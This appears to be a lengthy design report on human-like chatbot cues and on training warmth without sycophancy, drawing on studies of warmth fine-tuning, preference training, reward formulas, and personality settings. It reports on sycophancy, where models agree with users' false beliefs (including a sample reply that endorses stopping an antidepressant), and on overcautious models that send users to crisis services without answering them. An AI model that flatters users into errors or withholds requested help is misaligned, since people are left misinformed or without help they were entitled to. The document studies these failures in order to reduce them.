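| Claims of feeling or memory | None for feelings; accurate statements about stored data are useful | Attachment and delusion | Chat logs, which cannot establish cause |

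*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) best separates the effects of a chatbot's name, picture and wording. In the study, 1,256 people, nearly all American, asked a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or "bot#156", had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style. On a seven-point scale of how human the adviser seemed, the friendly style added 0.29 points, the photo 0.20 and the human name 0.01. A design team's time is probably better spent on the writing style and picture than on the name.

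Many studies change several human-like cues at once, so they can't isolate the effect of each one. For example, *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) compared a chatbot named "Jamie", shown with a human silhouette, to one named "AI-Bot-002", shown with a robot picture. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the picture.

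None of the three cues directly changed trust in the finance experiment. People who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, but this may be because some people are more inclined both to trust and to see things as human. The pattern still matters because it was strongest among people who knew little about finance. In this group, those who saw the adviser as more human were also more confident in its competence, and those with more confidence saw the investment as less risky.

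Adding a delay to a finished reply makes a chatbot slower in order to make it seem more human. Streaming a reply lets the user start reading sooner, because a language model produces text piece by piece and each piece is shown as it arrives. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, audited six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, with ten prompts each. They object to replies appearing phrase by phrase, which they describe as an animation that suggests thought, but their objection properly applies to added delays rather than streaming. One user of a menstrual-health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) correctly inferred from its speed that it wasn't human, remarking that "a human being couldn't type this fast". An artificial pause would have removed that clue.

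*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most worrying evidence on empathy and small talk. The researchers varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with the user by using a steering vector, a change to a model's internal activity that turns a trait up or down. Over several weeks, relationship-seeking versions made people feel better understood, disclose more and rely on the chatbot more, even as its appeal wore off. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so a team that tones down an effusive companion might increase attachment. The researchers point out that attachment also grows as novelty fades in healthy human relationships, so the measure alone does not establish harm.

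The effect of voice on attachment is harder to judge. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 people whose attachment scores had risen denied becoming emotionally attached, and gave the chatbot's unnatural, text-only style as one reason. This suggests that text creates some distance, although people are not always good at explaining their own feelings. The OpenAI and MIT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), compared text with voice directly. Whatever the effect on attachment, removing voice would shut out some blind users and people who have difficulty reading, so making the voice plainer is usually a better first step.

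Personality settings are worth offering for people who find a chatbot's warmth irritating, but leaving these choices entirely to users is risky because a lonely user may set the warmth to maximum. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people use sliders to adjust eight of a chatbot's personality traits during the conversation. Participants liked the control, and they also saw the chatbot as more human and reported more trust in it.

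### The case against "I"

Some critics want designers to stop making chatbots imitate people altogether. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls the wish to make machines seem human a "zombie idea", according to Kashmir Hill's *New York Times* reporting, quoted on FlowingData. When ChatGPT apologised in the first person for refusing a request, Shneiderman suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. His wording makes it clear that the company made the decision, which an apology from a chatbot character obscures.

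*Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023), written for the American consumer group Public Citizen, makes a broader case against human-like design. Bhat and Long propose interfaces that teach users what the system is, for example through notices about its limits and signs of uncertainty. Both approaches conflict with commercial incentives. In *Robert* (Hindi, 2025), the information scientist Lionel Robert calls users' dependence "problematic" but also "good for business".

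Shneiderman's wording is most useful for refusals, errors and decisions, where the user may need to appeal to somebody. In routine answers, users don't need to know who is responsible, and repeated sentences like "This system suggests boiling the pasta for nine minutes" become tiresome. Removing "I" everywhere might also achieve little. Freire and colleagues observe that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the product as a speaker, so a user can infer a mind from the verb as easily as from the pronoun.

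### What companies let their chatbots claim

Unlike the other cues, a statement such as "I missed you" is an assertion, and probably a false one. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) ranks deception rather than measured harm, and puts chatbots that claim human-likeness, agency and selfhood at Level 3, its most deceptive level. A chatbot that corrects users about these things is at Level 1.

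OpenAI has published the most detailed rules of the companies considered here, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version forbids its models from pretending to be human or to have feelings, but lets them respond naturally to pleasantries (OpenAI, 2025). They may say that they "love humanity" or are "rooting for you". In one of the document's examples, a user confesses romantic feelings, and the reply "I feel a special connection with you too" breaks the rules. In the approved reply, the model says the user's sense of closeness is natural, and acceptable if it does not lead to withdrawal from real relationships. The model neither claims nor denies having feelings in return.

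Politeness is sometimes hard to separate from a claim of feeling. When a user tells the chatbot that it is their favourite AI, the approved reply thanks them and adds "it means a lot". Most people would read that as politeness, but it is still a small claim of feeling, and someone who already believes the chatbot loves them may take it literally.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to the rules for adults on romance or feelings.

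Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that giving a chatbot a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". The company therefore aims for warmth without an implied inner life. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI keeps words such as "think" and "remember" because ordinary users understand them, but means them as metaphors. The company trains its models to explain that whether they are conscious is a complicated question, but Jang admitted that in practice they often just answered "no".

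Anthropic also avoids a flat answer about whether its chatbot, Claude, is conscious. *Background to Claude's uncertainty* describes how older system prompts directly pushed Claude to express uncertainty on the question. Google has treated a chatbot's apparent feelings more as a defect. Its 2023 overview of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, warned that replies might seem to suggest opinions or emotions, such as love or sadness, because the model had learned from human writing.

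However, a rule for the default persona does not cover every role users encounter. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025) varied the tasks it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and the chatbots took on a wide variety of human-like roles in response.

### Suleyman against Anthropic

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wants companies to build AI that does not seem conscious. In an August 2025 essay on "seemingly conscious AI", he argued that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious, but that people will come to believe a model is conscious if it seems to be. He also criticized work on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. He called it premature and dangerous, partly because he thought it would worsen users' delusions and dependence.

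Anthropic leaves open whether its models are conscious. A company document quoted in Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) states that more capable models are more likely to have experiences or interests that matter in their own right, as a person's do, though the company is not sure of this. If nobody knows whether a chatbot is conscious, it is odd to train it to deny consciousness confidently when people rely on it for facts.

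Claude's expressions of uncertainty about whether it is sentient are not independent evidence that the question is open. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* distinguishes two explanations for them: Anthropic may have rewarded uncertain answers, or it may have explained its reasoning to Claude and left room for a different conclusion. A user cannot tell from the reply which explanation is correct. People can also take model welfare seriously without believing what a model says about itself. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who does take it seriously warned that it would be "very bad" to grant whatever a model requests because it claims to be sentient.

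The dispute matters to a product team mainly because of what users conclude from the chatbot's answers, and on that point Suleyman has the stronger argument. Someone who suspects that he has awakened a conscious AI could easily take "I'm genuinely uncertain whether I have experiences" as a confession. But a flat "no" might not help him either, since he can decide that the company forces the chatbot to deny it. A more careful answer would leave the general question open but address his own case, for example: "Researchers disagree about whether AI could ever have experiences. Nothing in this conversation is evidence that this one does, or that you have changed it." An experiment could test whether this works better than a plain denial.

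### Whether reminders work

Another approach is to remind users at intervals that the chatbot is an AI. New York and California already require this of some chatbots. The idea is that people will not become attached to something if they remember that it cannot feel.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They mainly argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, users also gave their conversations emotional significance despite knowing that the chatbot was artificial. Participants in the ten-country experiment knew this too, and most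 still rated the chatbot as human-like.

Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could even strengthen their attachment to it, because the reminder might encourage them to confide. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not mock them or tell other people, and confiding tends to make people feel closer.

The two researchers also fear that reminders will hurt isolated people who feel supported only by a chatbot, by telling them it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, they suggest, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. That message cannot show that a reminder would have strengthened the wish, and the researchers draw on related research rather than a trial of reminders, but their argument does show that a required reminder cannot be assumed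 harmless.

A man who believes he has awakened a conscious AI will agree with the reminder "I am an AI", because that is part of his delusion. A useful reminder would have to contradict what is false in his belief. The chatbot might tell someone in Brooks's position that it has not tested his theory and that he should show the theory to a mathematician before contacting anyone else.

Users' understanding of what a chatbot is may matter more than how often they are reminded that it is an AI. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites research suggesting that users who think of a chatbot as a statistical language model respond differently from those who think of it as a conscious being. This favours a plain explanation at the start and a direct answer whenever someone asks, over a banner every few hours. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may do less harm when the conversation is less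 emotional. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study how best to phrase reminders. Where the law sets how often reminders appear, the team can still choose the wording, and "You're chatting with an AI. It can make mistakes" is gentler than "Remember, nobody is here".

### No more than the function needs

Given such patchy evidence, a sensible rule is that a cue should imply no more than the product's function requires. For each cue, the team writes down what a reasonable user would infer from it, then checks whether the inference is true and whether the product needs it. Judging by the ten-country experiment, the rule will probably reduce engagement somewhat. It is also little help with companion chatbots, because their function is company and almost any cue can serve it.

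Users of a banking assistant, for example, want to find a payment, freeze a card or learn why a transfer failed. None of these tasks needs a face, so the assistant can do without a photo. A human name alone does little harm, judging by the finance experiment, but it also adds little, and "the bank's assistant" is clearer. Friendly wording needs more care, especially near anything the bank sells, because it may most reassure the customers who know least about finance.

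The assistant should still be kind. If a customer reports a stolen card, it might reply, "That's a horrible thing to discover. The card is now frozen, and nobody can use it." The first sentence acknowledges the situation without claiming to share the customer's feelings. When the bank declines a request, "The bank needs a staff member to review limits above £2,000" is better than "I'm afraid I can't do that", following Shneiderman's principle. The assistant should not use an artificial typing delay. If the system takes six seconds to search a year of payments, the screen can show that it is searching.

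A language tutor chatbot needs many of the human-like cues that a bank's chatbot should leave out. Learners come to practise small talk, a voice helps them learn pronunciation, and slang and emoji are part of how people write to their friends. Learners also need sentences about love, grief and family frustrations, so the tutor should be able to say things like "I feel sad".

The solution is to put those sentences in an exercise with a visible beginning and end. For ten minutes the learner talks to Marta, a waitress in Porto who misses her brother. Then the exercise ends and the tutor goes over the verbs. Marta can have feelings, like a character in a textbook, but the tutor shouldn't. If the learner skips a day, a notification that reads "Marta is sad you didn't come" uses the character to bring the learner back and teaches no Portuguese. "Ten words from Tuesday are ready to review" gives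 the learner a reason to return that is related to learning.

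## Training a warm tone that does not agree with everything

A banking assistant can be friendly at little risk because it rarely has to contradict customers about anything painful. General assistants and companion chatbots often have to. Suppose a user writes: "I started sertraline five days ago and I still feel awful. I think that means it doesn't work for me, so I'm going to stop." Sertraline, a common antidepressant, usually takes several weeks to work, so the user is wrong, and stopping could leave a depressed person without treatment.

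Here are three possible replies. The last column applies the rough check of deleting the friendly phrases.

| Tone | Reply | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | "Five days is too short to judge. Sertraline usually takes several weeks. Do not stop without asking the prescriber." | All of it |
| Sycophantic | "I'm so sorry. You know your own body better than anyone, and if it isn't helping, stopping makes sense. I'm proud of you for listening to yourself." | Agreement with a mistake |
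| Warm and correct | "Five days of waiting, and still feeling awful, is hard. It's too soon to tell whether it works, though, because sertraline usually takes a few weeks. Please talk to whoever prescribed it before you stop, and get help today if you feel worse or think about harming yourself. Have you had any side effects?" | The cold reply's advice, a warning and a useful question |

A kind pharmacist routinely sympathizes with customers while still disagreeing with them. It is less clear whether a company can train a model to do this reliably, or whether training it to sympathize also makes it more likely to give in when it should disagree.

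### Five models made warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of training models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass.

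The test used four sets of questions with checkable answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling or an attitude towards the chatbot, and others stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, so the figures below show only how much worse the warm models did than the originals on the same messages.

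| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An expression of deference to the model | 5.24 |
| An expression of any emotion | 8.87 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the set, so even 7.43 points is a big increase. The message about sertraline combines the conditions in which the warm models did worst.

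The paper's abstract reports a much larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The averages are probably lower because they pool five models and four question sets that differed widely. In a breakdown by type of message, Qwen-32b lost more than 20 points in its worst conditions, while GPT-4o's losses stayed below 10 points. The abstract's range fits the worse combinations of model, question set and message, so the averages are a better guide for a typical question.

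Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They also scored about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A team that ran only those standard tests would have missed the problem. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

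In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same replies, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have done worse as well.

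Asking for warmth in a system prompt lowered accuracy less than fine-tuning did, and less consistently. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b.

### A second control points the other way

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) that the *Nature* study lacked a neutral comparison. They rebuilt its training data on a larger scale, using 15,870 conversations from the same public source, and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used the *Nature* study's warm rewriting, and one matched the tone to the topic. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran 11 tests on each.

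Training on the original replies, with no change of tone, did at least as much damage overall as training on the warm ones. Averaging the results for the three models on the four question sets that both studies used gives the following changes, in percentage points:

| Question set | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
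| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Conspiracy theories, scored for honesty | −3.3 | +5.0 | +20.3 |

The last row comes from an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gave without pressure. The averages in this row mean little because the three models' results differed so much. After training on the original replies, one model lost 26 points and another gained 32.

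Shi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the warm models in the *Nature* study to distribution shift. The models were trained on long, casual conversations but tested on single factual questions, and that kind of training makes a model worse at answering such questions. If this explanation is right, the models would have become less accurate whatever their tone.

However, the cold models in that study did not decline. The two results need not contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, both of which make a model more likely to lose earlier skills. The cold control left out Llama-8b, the one model in the *Nature* study that also lost general knowledge. When a small model is trained on a lot of ill-suited data, the general damage may be large enough to hide any effect of tone.

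The comparisons also differ in which model wrote the replies. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies, so they differed mainly in style. In the later study, GPT-4o wrote the warm replies, but an older ChatGPT had written the neutral ones. If GPT-4o corrected some of the older model's mistakes while rewriting its replies, those corrections could have offset harm from the warm tone.

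Finally, the later study was poorly suited to detecting an increase in sycophancy. Its questions on misconceptions and medicine were multiple choice, so a model could not soften its answers. On its sycophancy test, Llama avoided the sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before any training, so warmth training could hardly have lowered its score.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives the *Nature* study some support. Using a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests removed most of the general damage. They then compared uniformly warm replies with replies whose tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm for users seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On the honesty test, uniform warmth lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. Matching the tone to the task lowered two models' scores by 8 and 6 points and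 raised the other's by 20.

The matched version wasn't better at everything. Uniform warmth did at least as well on misconceptions and medicine, and Llama's coding score fell 11 points after the matched training. Llama's rate of avoiding sycophantic answers more than doubled, from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still gave the sycophantic answer about nine times out of ten.

The evidence suggests that uniform warmth makes models less reliable, especially with sad or mistaken users, partly because of poorly chosen training data. How far this applies to the best models of late 2026 is unknown. The *Nature* study used models from 2024, and GPT-4o lost the least reliability of the three in the breakdown by message type. What both teams tested is much closer to a small company fine-tuning an open model to sound like a friend.

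### Whether the two traits can be separated

When OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in November 2025, a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in the model. Because the company can train and test them separately, "the model can be friendlier to talk to without becoming more agreeable", according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*. The statement included no figures.

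Anthropic has described a trade-off in its own models. It gave them older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and measured how often they changed course. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, while Opus 4.5 did so only 10% of the time. Testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced the tendency in Opus. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Opus also did very well on a different test of sycophancy over many turns.

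Studies of models' internal activity are more encouraging for OpenAI. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) summarizes research finding that sycophantic agreement and flattery correspond to independent patterns of activity, and that the pattern for sycophancy is independent of the one for truthfulness. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides agreement into three kinds, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. It finds that these are also distinct inside models and argues that each may need a different remedy.

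There may be nothing in a model's design that makes a warm model sycophantic. But fine-tuning works on examples, and if the warm examples are also agreeable, the model learns both traits. People often soften the truth to be kind, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, so ordinary human writing contains many examples that are both warm and agreeable. A team that wants only the warmth has to supply warm examples that disagree with the user.

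### Paired examples of kind disagreement

The most direct way is to train on pairs of replies to the same message. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, a developer marks one reply as better, and training makes it more probable relative to the other. For the sertraline message, the developer would mark the warm, correct reply as better than the sycophantic one. The two should be about equally warm and equally long, so that the model mainly learns to make the correction. A second pair, with the cold reply rejected, teaches the tone.

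The set also needs examples in which the user is right. If someone has taken a full dose for ten weeks without any change and thinks the drug may not be working, the preferred reply should agree and suggest going back to the doctor. Without such examples, the model might learn to contradict people whenever they are sad, which would make it as useless for checking a belief as a model that always agrees.

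*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) offers some evidence that preference training helps with a related failure, in which a reply is warm but doesn't help. In one example, a frightened user who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A poor reply suggests taking time and leaning on friends but doesn't mention unemployment benefits. Raters score replies by mentally deleting the supportive sentences, much like the rough check above.

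In scenarios that combined distress with a practical constraint, one model offered sympathy without practical help 52.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 13.8% after preference training. This failure is distinct from sycophancy, because a reply can flatter a plan and still list every step. In one set of replies, 35.0% were sycophantic but only 7.5% left out practical help. Ariel and Laban also scored the opposite mistake, offering solutions to someone who only wanted comfort, and the worst model made it 41.9% of the time. A team that corrects only for empty sympathy could end up with a chatbot that makes this opposite mistake.

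Writing good pairs by hand is slow, so developers often have a stronger "teacher" model produce them, but the teacher may pass on its own habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that a trained model could pick up sycophancy from its teacher even through pairs that looked neutral. Developers therefore have to test the trained model, because reading a sample of the pairs would not be enough.

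Anthropic has described using a version of this method. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not.

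Anthropic collected the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was sycophantic less often on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because so much else changed between the models.

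It chose relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. For a team worried about delusions, spirituality might be a better place to start, because the rate of sycophancy was higher and a belief in a private revelation is harder to check than a complaint about a boyfriend.

### Rewarding warmth only when the answer is right

Reinforcement learning shifts a model towards replies that score well, so a score based mainly on empathy does little to keep the model accurate. Shi and colleagues trained one small model with a score centred on empathy, plus terms for reply length and quality. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest under pressure. They ran the training only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though the direction is what one would expect.

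Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. How a team combines the two matters. Suppose a grader scores the sycophantic sertraline reply 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for accuracy, and the cold reply 0.1 and 1.0. Adding the scores gives:

- sycophantic: 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2
- cold: 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1

If the scores for warmth and accuracy are simply added, a warm but wrong reply can score higher than a cold but correct one. A reply that is both warm and correct would score higher than either, but a model can only learn from replies it produces, and early in training it may not produce that one. It is safer to give inaccurate replies no reward and to rank the accurate ones by warmth. This works for medicine or arithmetic, where a grader can compare the reply with a reference answer, but not for questions that have no reference answer, such as whether a user should leave her husband.

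Another proposal penalises a chatbot for echoing the user's mood. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests this score:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Similarity measures how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches that of the message. At a similarity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Below 0.3 there is no penalty, so the model isn't rewarded for becoming hostile. The paper's "sycophancy penalty" would miss the sertraline case. A cheerful reply congratulating the user on stopping would not be penalized, while the correct reply might be penalized slightly for acknowledging that the wait is hard. The formula is a theoretical proposal, and at most it might help with a chatbot that deepens a user's despair by matching it.

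### Matching the tone to the topic

In November 2025, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that most people want a single assistant that adapts, with more empathy on health or relationships and more directness on search and copywriting. The matched training that Shi and colleagues tried is similar, but they used a professional tone for medical questions and kept warmth for emotional support.

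The sertraline message falls under both headings. Shi and colleagues assigned tone by the dataset each example came from, which they acknowledge is coarse because real messages mix needs. A better scheme would set the tone for each message, or even each sentence, so that the acknowledgement is warm and the dosage information plain. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly does this by shifting the reward's weights at every turn between understanding the user, comforting them and offering help. None of these weights is for accuracy, so a team would still have to reward it separately.

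Emotional wording can also make a model too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of feeling to medical questions, the untuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services without answering. Someone anxious about a rash still needs medical information about it. Fine-tuning on the task-matched examples reduced the drop to 4 points.

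### Disagreeable users and agreeable characters

In most friendly training data, the users are friendly too, and the model has little to disagree with. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and hard to please, and paired them with replies that were warm and calming but did not give in. The title is a little misleading, since the user has the disagreeable persona, not the chatbot.

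In tests on four small models, those trained on the full pairs of user messages and replies complied with requests for harmful material less often than those trained on ordinary warm replies. They also sounded warmer than the original models. Rewriting only the users' messages kept the models safe but did not reliably make them warmer, so both parts of the pair mattered.

This is encouraging, but refusing to help with violence is a different skill from correcting a sad person's mistake, and Cheung and Yang did not test factual accuracy under social pressure. In their own example, a user asks how to torture someone, and the improved model replies sweetly that it is not sure what the user means. That evasion is safe, but a similar reply about sertraline would leave the user's mistaken belief uncorrected.

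A chatbot's persona can also affect how much it agrees with users. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and sent them opinions that invited agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation was very strong in some models (0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B), but in the largest, with 20 billion parameters, the more agreeable characters agreed less.

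Most models were less sycophantic with a character than without one. Llama's average agreement score was 0.36 as a plain assistant and 0.05 in character. One possible reason is that a character has views to defend, which a generic assistant lacks. Shah and colleagues classified the replies with a keyword-based program, and their prompts concerned opinions rather than facts, so the result doesn't show that a lively persona will make a chatbot truthful. It does suggest that a persona description should include what the character won't go along with, not only that it is kind.

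### Instructions in the system prompt

OpenAI's guide for developers, *Shaping your agent’s personality*, recommends defining a chatbot's personality in the system prompt. For the sertraline case, useful instructions might read: "Acknowledge the user's feelings in one sentence, then answer. If the user states something false, say so plainly. Do not change a correct answer unless the user gives new evidence."

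System prompts can have a large effect on a chatbot's accuracy when users challenge its answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several system prompts and repeatedly challenged its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model was right 81.9% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when instructed to agree and validate.

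They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with these versions, and 198 others use them for feedback on emails. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, even though its prompt included an instruction to stay respectful. The prompt did not call for warmth, however, so this result is only weak evidence of how people would rate a reply that is both warm and correct. People rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, which suggests that a company gains little approval by making a model more sycophantic than it already is. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest gain.

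The effects of a prompt are also hard to predict. Shi and colleagues tested eight prompts on two models. A prompt demanding warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while one that reserved warmth for emotional content produced its best score. On Llama, the first prompt halved accuracy in medical reasoning but raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, probably because its detail also encouraged step-by-step working. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time on their hard test. A team should therefore test its prompt on the exact model it will ship, and again whenever the supplier updates that model.

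### Letting users set the tone

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone several times in 2025. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*, recounts that the company withdrew one update as too sycophantic (its training had relied partly on users' thumbs-up ratings), then made GPT-5 friendlier after people complained that it was cold. Letting users choose the tone is one response to such complaints. In November, OpenAI released *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which made the default model warmer and revised a menu of preset personalities. In December it added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, when some users were already complaining about the tone of GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

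The presets on OpenAI's help page include Friendly, Candid, Professional, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says they change how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. Its sample replies are mostly consistent with this. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that someone read an hour ago but hasn't answered, the Friendly reply is "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", and the Efficient one is "You are assuming intent from silence." Neither reply supports the worry, which matters much more than the tone for someone inclined to suspicion.

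ChatGPT's warmth control has three settings, More, Default and Less. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how each would answer a request for interview tips. The warmer reply begins "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The cooler reply also mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are short illustrations rather than test results, but the warmer reply gives less advice, and its encouragement makes the gap hard to notice.

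The cooler settings suit people who want plain prose at work and people who find sympathy irritating. Warmth is useful too. One reader replied to Simo's post that having ChatGPT as something like a friend had strengthened their human relationships, because it met needs that other people found hard to meet. A single default would serve these users less well than a choice of settings.

The danger of any adjustable personality is that the people most at risk will choose the warmest setting. It is unclear who chooses which setting, but a grieving person has an obvious reason to ask for more warmth, and someone with a growing delusion may experience a cooler reply as hostility. Simo acknowledges the problem by saying that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. The *Nature* study gives reason to fear that a control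 meant to change only warmth can also increase agreement, particularly for users who are sad.

The settings also stay in place across all chats, including those already under way, so a person who chose More warmth while well keeps it if they become ill. OpenAI said in November 2025 that ChatGPT could offer to update these preferences when it detected a user asking for a certain style. This is convenient for someone who keeps asking for shorter answers, but someone who keeps asking the chatbot to be kinder and stop arguing could end up with one that disagrees less just when they need it to disagree.

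A company can do all this without removing the warmth control. Warmth can be adjusted precisely, at least in research. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* adjusted a model's friendliness in five steps, and 297 people who checked the results perceived the steps as even and the text as no less coherent. Coherent text can still be inaccurate, so a company should put the same questions to its chatbot at every level of warmth, including questions from sad users with false beliefs, and hold each level to the same standard.

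Seven personalities, three levels of warmth and three of enthusiasm already make 63 combinations. A team short of time can start by testing the friendliest preset with warmth and enthusiasm at their highest levels. If that version tells the user to stop taking sertraline, the company should cap the warmth setting until it has fixed the training.

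## Limiting the effects of memory and long conversations

A chatbot may handle the sertraline message well at the start of a chat but badly three weeks later. "That's an interesting idea, tell me more" does no harm as a single reply to an odd thought. After a thousand similar replies, a sleepless user may have had no other response to his ideas all week, and the chatbot may have become more likely to reply that way again.

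### Why behaviour changes over many turns

A model's input includes the conversation so far, so the system prompt makes up a smaller share of it as the chat goes on. A 500-word prompt is most of the input when a chat begins, but only 1.6% of it after 100 exchanges of 300 words each. Developers train models to give the system prompt extra weight, so its influence doesn't fall in proportion, but it does seem to fall. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model departed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) points out that the model was Llama 2, from 2023, talking to a copy of itself. The eight-round figure is therefore a poor guide to current products. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites more recent work, which finds that several kinds of model follow instructions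 less well as a conversation grows.

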